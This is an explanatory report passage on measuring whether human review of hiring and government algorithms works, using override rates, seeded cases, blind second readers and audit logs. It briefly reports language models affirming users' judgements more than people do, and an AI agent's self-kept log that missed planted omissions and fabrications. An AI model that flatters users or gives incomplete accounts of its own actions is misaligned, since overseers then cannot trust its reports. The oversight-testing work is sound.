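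False alarms at these rates would defeat the purpose of the check. Across the five models, reviewers rejected 60% of correct recommendations that came with detailed accounts. A reviewer with that rate would send back 468 of the company's 780 correct rejections, plus the 20 wrong ones if it caught them all. At half an hour each, those 488 files would take 244 hours, and the senior recruiter has 40. The rate may differ for job applications, since the models were reviewing restaurant recommendations, and newer models may be better reviewers. Still, a company considering this arrangement should measure how often the model rejects good work, and give it the CV and the criteria without the tool's description of how careful it was.

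### Why people don't raise concerns

Fear of blame and the lack of a working route explain some of the failure to escalate cases, as with the UK border staff who didn't know how to report errors. Banks (2026) suggests in *Humans-around-the-loop* that relationships explain more of it. Banks argues that people develop professional expertise by working with others, rather than simply carrying it around and applying it to a machine, so how well someone oversees an AI system depends on their relationships with colleagues, developers and the people their decisions affect.

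AI can weaken the first of these. A manager who was unsure about an application would once have asked a colleague. A score of 38 looks like an answer, so she may not ask, and after a year of not asking she may find a colleague's disagreement harder to take. Banks cites a study in which leading language models affirmed users' judgements 49% more often than people did, and users preferred the models that affirmed them. A manager who checks a doubtful rejection with a chatbot may therefore get agreement when a colleague would have objected.

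Distance from developers makes faults harder to report. The manager knows that two-column CVs are common among designers, and the vendor's engineers know how the software processes a page, but they may not realise that each side has half the explanation. Banks notes that advocates of user-centred design want developers to study how people work together, as well as consulting individual experts. An engineer who watched the manager read files for an hour might well notice the missing column before she thought to report it.

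The same reasoning applies to applicants. A manager who never speaks to the applicants she rejects has little chance to learn that a "career break" was a misread date. The applicant, who has only a no-reply email address, may not know there is anyone to tell about the error.

Banks's essay is an argument from sociology and organisational research, and it doesn't test whether closer relationships lead people to report more problems. But the obvious measures would take little time or money. Five managers could spend half an hour a week discussing a few difficult files, a total of two and a half working hours a week. The vendor could name an engineer for them to call, and the rejection email could name a person who will read the reply.

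## How to test whether the review works

The override rate, the share of recommendations that the reviewer rejects, is the easiest measure of a review, but it is weak evidence that the review works. The reviewer in the running example overrides 51 of the tool's 800 recommended rejections, or 6.4%, and rescues 12 of the 20 suitable applicants among them. Someone who picked 51 of the 800 at random would have the same override rate but would rescue only about one. A perfect reviewer would override only 20, or 2.5%, so a lower rate can mean a better review.

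Frequent overrides can also do harm. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) cites evidence from several US jurisdictions that judges often override a risk tool's advice to release defendants, which has raised detention rates. Green therefore objects to guidance that treats frequent agreement with a tool as a sign that nobody is really deciding, a standard by which these judges would look like good overseers.

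The override rate does set an upper limit on how many errors a reviewer corrects, because every correction is an override. If she overrides a share r of the recommendations and the tool is wrong in a share p, her hit rate h obeys

h ≤ r / p

If a tool is wrong 10% of the time and a reviewer overrides 1% of its recommendations, the reviewer corrects at most a tenth of its errors.

### Polish job centres and Spanish police

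Early statistics suggest that staff overrode just under 1% of the results from Poland's tool for sorting unemployed people, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. If the tool was wrong at least 1% of the time, staff must have left some errors in place, but the override rate can't show how many.

Accepting a result does not show that staff agreed with the tool. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed. Staff usually accepted results because they lacked time.

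An override rate also misses any influence that staff have before the tool produces its result. Polish staff had to choose one of 22 set answers to record what each person described as their main obstacle to work. HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018) reports that some staff adjusted the profile to suit the person's expectations. A clerk who does this by choosing a different answer changes the outcome without overriding anything. In other offices, the computer effectively decided. A national average hides these differences, so it is more useful to compare offices and ask why their rates differ. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) identifies policy, organisation, professionalism and technology as the four kinds of factor that shaped oversight in the Polish system.

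Spain's VioGén system estimates the risk that a man who has attacked his partner or former partner will do so again. In the version introduced in 2019, a police officer marks 35 risk factors as present or absent, and the system assigns one of five risk levels, which determines how much protection the woman receives. Officers kept the automatic score in 95% of cases, according to *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), which Eticas conducted without access to the system's data.

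Eticas infers that officers treat the score as more than a recommendation. That may be right, but officers could only raise a score, not lower it. The 95% of scores they left unchanged may therefore include some they thought were too high.

The figure is also old, since it comes from a 2014 study, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020). The 2019 revision added a separate calculation of the risk of a lethal attack, and the number of high-risk cases almost doubled. If the revised scores were more accurate, the earlier ones had underestimated the risk to many women, and officers' changes hadn't corrected this.

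Spain introduced VioGén 2 in October 2024 and a new police protocol on 1 July 2025 (Spain's Ministry of Territorial Policy and Democratic Memory, 2025). The new model drops the lowest risk level, "no apreciado" (no risk detected) (*Incremento en la protección policial a madres víctimas de violencia de género*, El Periódico de Ceuta). That level covered 45% of active cases in 2021. Officers may no longer keep 95% of scores now that the scores, the levels and the procedure have changed.

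### Seeded cases

An organisation can test the review by placing seeded cases, which contain a known error, among real cases and checking whether the reviewer notices. Airports test baggage screeners this way. Software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag, records whether the screener spots it, and then notifies her that it was a test.

The invented company could write applications from fictional people who clearly meet every criterion, and have the dashboard recommend rejecting them. Two colleagues should first agree, without seeing any score, that each applicant is suitable. Some of these applications should reproduce the tool's known faults, such as losing half of a two-column CV. Others should contain no technical fault and describe good applicants with unusual careers, because a reviewer who catches every missing page may still fail to notice that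 these recommendations are wrong.

The company can estimate her hit rate from the share of seeds she catches. It can't get this rate from real cases because it doesn't know which of the 800 people are suitable. Her false-alarm rate can come from real cases, since the people she advances get interviews.

### How many seeds are enough

Suppose she catches 18 of 20 seeds. Her true hit rate may not be 90%, because a weaker reviewer could have been lucky and a better one unlucky. The 95% confidence interval for her hit rate runs from about 68% to 99%. The lower end is the rate at which she would catch 18 or more only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which she would catch 18 or fewer only 2.5% of the time.

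| Seeds caught | Hit rate in the test | True hit rates consistent with it |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 90% | 55% to 99.7% |
| 18 of 20 | 90% | 68% to 99% |
| 45 of 50 | 90% | 78% to 97% |
| 90 of 100 | 90% | 82% to 95% |

A reviewer who catches every seeded error may still miss others. If she misses a share m of errors, the chance that she catches all 60 seeded errors is (1 − m)^60. This falls to 5% when m is about 4.9%, so a perfect score on 60 seeds makes it unlikely that she misses more than one error in 20. This upper limit on her miss rate is approximately 3 / n, where n is the number of seeds. With 20 seeds and no misses, the limit is about 14% (the approximation gives 15%), and lowering it to 1% takes about 300 seeds.

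These calculations assume that the seeds resemble the errors the company cares about and that each is a separate test. Sixty copies of the two-column fault mostly test whether she knows about two-column CVs. Pooling results across managers can also hide one manager's poor result. If five managers each get 20 seeds and together catch 90, four may have caught all of theirs and the fifth only half.

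Adding 20 seeds to the 800 rejections also raises the share of wrong recommendations from one in 40 to about one in 20. This may make the reviewer more alert, so the test could overstate her usual hit rate. The easiest solution is to seed at the same rate in every round, so that the test reflects normal conditions. Reviewing the seeds takes two hours a round at six minutes a file, and their presence may help her stay alert.

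### Seeding among real people

A seed should never be a real applicant with an altered recommendation. If the company changes a suitable person's result from "advance" to "reject" and the manager misses it, that person loses an interview because of the test. A fictional applicant avoids this problem but can still displace a real one. If the manager advances 18 fictional applicants, they take up 18 of the 200 interview slots. A colleague who has the list of seeds should remove them and return their slots to real applicants before any emails go out.

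Fictional test cases are riskier in a police system, where a fictional woman rated at high risk could draw an officer away from a real woman in danger. Police could instead test officers on a separate set of fictional cases, although officers who know they are being tested will probably be more careful than usual.

The company should tell managers that it uses seeds, but not which files are seeds. Secret tests are likely to damage trust once people discover them, and fear of blame already discourages reviewers from reporting problems. If a missed seed leads to a disciplinary meeting, managers have a reason to advance anyone whose application looks slightly odd, which raises the false-alarm rate. They may also start to treat strange but real applications as tests. Telling managers soon afterwards what they missed is more useful than disciplining them, because hiring otherwise gives them almost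 no feedback about wrongful rejections.

Finally, someone has to delete the seeds from the company's data. A fictional applicant left in the database could distort the diversity statistics or end up in the next version's training data.

### Second readers and hidden recommendations

In a blind second review, a colleague judges the same file without seeing the tool's output or the first decision. Unlike seeding, this tests the manager on real applicants, but errors are so rare that the colleague has to read many files to find one. The manager has upheld 749 rejections, eight of them wrong. A colleague who rereads 100 of these at random spends ten hours and has about a 32% chance of drawing none of the eight.

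The percentage of cases on which two readers agree can be misleading. If each advances 6.4% of the files, they will agree on 88% of them even if they choose at random, because they both reject nearly everyone. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa, a measure of agreement between two readers who judge the same cases, is 0 when they agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. If chance alone would produce 88% agreement, then 94% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.5. A low kappa may mean that one reader is careless or that the criteria are vague, so someone has to look at the cases on which the readers differ, without assuming that the second reader is right.

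To find out how much the tool influences the manager, the company can hide its recommendation on a random half of the files. Suppose the tool recommends rejecting 800 applicants, and she advances 36 of the 400 whose recommendation is hidden and 12 of the 400 whose recommendation she can see. Seeing the recommendation lowers the share she advances from 9% to 3%, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 3 to 9 percentage points. The test doesn't show whether this influence is good. If most of the extra people she advances when the recommendation is hidden do badly at interview, the recommendation was helping her.

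A company whose playbook requires the reviewer to judge each file before seeing the recommendation already has similar data. Suppose she initially rates 80 of the 800 as suitable and, after seeing the recommendations, advances 51. In about three hours, a colleague can read the 29 she dropped and look for good judgements she abandoned. Participants in Langer and colleagues' seminar discussed comparisons of this kind, between different designs for the reviewer's screen, as a way to evaluate oversight. Langer and colleagues think organisations can make oversight effective only by adjusting it repeatedly.

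### Time, groups and outcomes

Time per case is a good way to spot reviews that can't have happened, since nobody reads an application in four seconds. The company should look at the whole distribution, because an average of six minutes could come from 400 files that took 12 minutes each and 400 that took a few seconds each. Comparing files reviewed early and late in the day also helps. A minimum time is a poor target, because a manager can meet it by leaving files open.

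Comparing overrides between groups can reveal bias that the reviewer adds. Green cites studies in which US judges made harsher decisions about Black defendants than about white defendants with the same risk score. The people compared need to have similar scores. Otherwise, the comparison can't separate the reviewer's behaviour from the tool's.

But equal override rates don't prove fairness. In the earlier example about age, 350 of the 800 rejected applicants were over 40, including all 20 who were suitable. A manager who overrode 6.4% of the rejections in each age group would advance about 22 older applicants and 29 younger ones, and all 29 would be unsuitable. If a tool's errors fall mainly on one group, a good reviewer will override it more often for that group.

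The best evidence is the actual outcome, when it can be observed. For example, London police using live facial recognition could verify a match by checking the person's identity. According to Green, they judged matches to be correct at three times the true rate.

An employer learns the outcome only for people it interviews or hires. If 12 of the 51 people the manager rescued turn out to be suitable, her success rate is 24%, with a 95% interval of roughly 13% to 38%. Only 2.5% of all 800 are suitable, so she clearly chooses better than chance.

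Outcomes are especially difficult to interpret in VioGén. In 2022, police in Madrid accepted a low-risk score for Lobna Hemid and sent her home without further protection, and her husband killed her seven weeks later, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). A case like this warrants an investigation, but it can't show how often officers should have raised a score.

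Adding up the cases doesn't show whether the scores work either. Of 15 women killed in 2014 after reporting their attacker, 14 had one of the two lowest risk levels, according to a leaked document reported by AlgorithmWatch. Eticas' figures show that 94% of all active cases had those levels in 2015. The two percentages are nearly the same, as they would be if the scores had no bearing on who was killed, but 15 deaths are too few to establish this. And if a woman with a high score comes to no harm, the score may have been wrong, or the police may have kept her safe.

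### Should organisations have to prove it first?

Green thinks organisations should have to show that oversight works before they rely on it. He examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms, and found two flaws. First, most research suggests that people can't reliably do what the policies ask of them. Second, the policies therefore legitimise faulty tools, because a promise of human review reassures the public and lawmakers without fixing the tools.

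Green's main example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing. The court worried about errors and bias in such scores, so it required warnings and relied on judges' discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction here, because a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences. If the court didn't trust the score, he argues, it should have demanded a better one or kept it out of sentencing.

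The policies also shift blame. After a faulty facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the police chief blamed sloppy investigators, though he had said himself that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green wants the leaders and vendors who chose such a system to bear more of the responsibility.

He proposes that a government agency should first justify using an algorithm at all. Some uses would be banned. For others, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If people are to oversee it, the agency would test the combination of people and algorithm, first with members of the public in a laboratory and then with the staff who would use it. It would assume that oversight doesn't work until the tests show otherwise. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan, and the agency would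 keep monitoring overrides after launch.

One objection is that testing takes too much time. A company would need about 350 seeded cases under each arrangement, or 70 hours of reading in total, to distinguish a review that catches 60% of errors from one that catches 70%. A small employer can't do that for every tool. A vendor with fifty customers could, although its results might not apply to an employer whose managers have half as much time for each review. The Swedish breast screening trial shows that a thorough test of people and software together is possible, but it involved nearly 106,000 women.

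It is harder to test the review when no one can later find out whether a decision was right, such as whether a rejected applicant would have been good at the job. Seeded test cases avoid this problem only by using clear cases, and much of hiring involves unclear ones. Strictly requiring proof might therefore rule out tools for decisions where nobody can prove that people do well either.

A stronger objection is that when the evidence is lacking, Green mostly defaults to leaving the decision to people, even though nobody has tested their judgement.

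Green accepts that algorithms often predict more accurately than public servants. In the running example, even if nobody reviews the other 800, a manager who reads the top 200 finds four times as many suitable people as one who reads 200 at random.

Green replies that rejecting an algorithm doesn't mean keeping things as they are, since an organisation can improve human decisions in other ways. A fair test would therefore compare the tool alone, people alone and people with the tool, on the same cases and with the same number of working hours. His argument is strongest where an organisation cites human review as the reason a doubtful tool is safe, because it is then making a claim about the review and should have evidence for it.

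### What an auditor should ask for

The claim "A manager reviews every rejection" is too vague for an auditor to check. Zhao (2026) argues in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that a claim must specify four things before anyone looks at the evidence: a policy and its version, the actions and period the claim covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and a rule for reaching a verdict.

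The company could restate its claim to say that, before each rejection email for this job went out in March, a trained manager had rated the applicant on every criterion in version 3 of the playbook. The auditor would compare the manager's entries with the email provider's list of messages. One rejection without an earlier entry contradicts the claim, if no entries have gone missing. To support the claim, the auditor has to match every rejection to an earlier entry and know that the email list is complete. If a necessary record is missing, she cannot determine whether the claim is true and should name the record that would have settled it.

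Zhao proves that a company's own log alone can never show that the company reviewed every rejection it sent. Suppose the log contains 800 rejections, each with a proper review. The company may have sent exactly 800, or it may have sent 801 and neither reviewed nor logged the last one. The log is identical in both cases, so an auditor who reads nothing else can't tell which happened.

Digital signatures can show that nobody has altered the log entries, but not that every rejection has one. Zhao cites an experiment in which the software running an AI agent kept a tamper-evident log about itself. Checks on that log found none of the 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while checks on a log kept outside the software found all 28.

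The auditor needs a second record that the audited body doesn't control. In Zhao's invented example, this is the log of an email gateway run by another team at the same firm. That may be enough to check one department, but an auditor of the whole employer should get records from outside it, such as the email provider's list or a job board's count of applications. She should compare these with the review log in both directions. A rejection without a review entry may mean that nobody read the file, and an entry without an application may mean that somebody invented it.

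Even complete records can't show what the manager understood when she clicked. The auditor needs test results as well as logs.

| The company's claim | Evidence to ask for | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| A manager reviews every rejection | Review entries matched to an outside list of rejections | How carefully she read |
| Reviewers catch the tool's errors | Seeds planted and caught, by type, with confidence intervals and false alarms | Errors that nobody thought to seed |
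| Reviewers make up their own minds | Decisions with the recommendation shown and hidden | Whether the tool's influence helps or harms |
| The review is fair | Overrides by group at similar scores, with blind second readings | Small groups, where chance can hide a difference |
| Reviewers have enough time | Opening times from the vendor's server, and staff hours | Whether anyone was reading while a file was open |

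She should ask for every test the company ran, including any it abandoned, because the company could make a weak review look good by running five tests and showing her only the best one. For each result, the company should state the version of the tool and which managers took part. She should also plant some errors of her own, since the company may have chosen ones its managers already know how to find.
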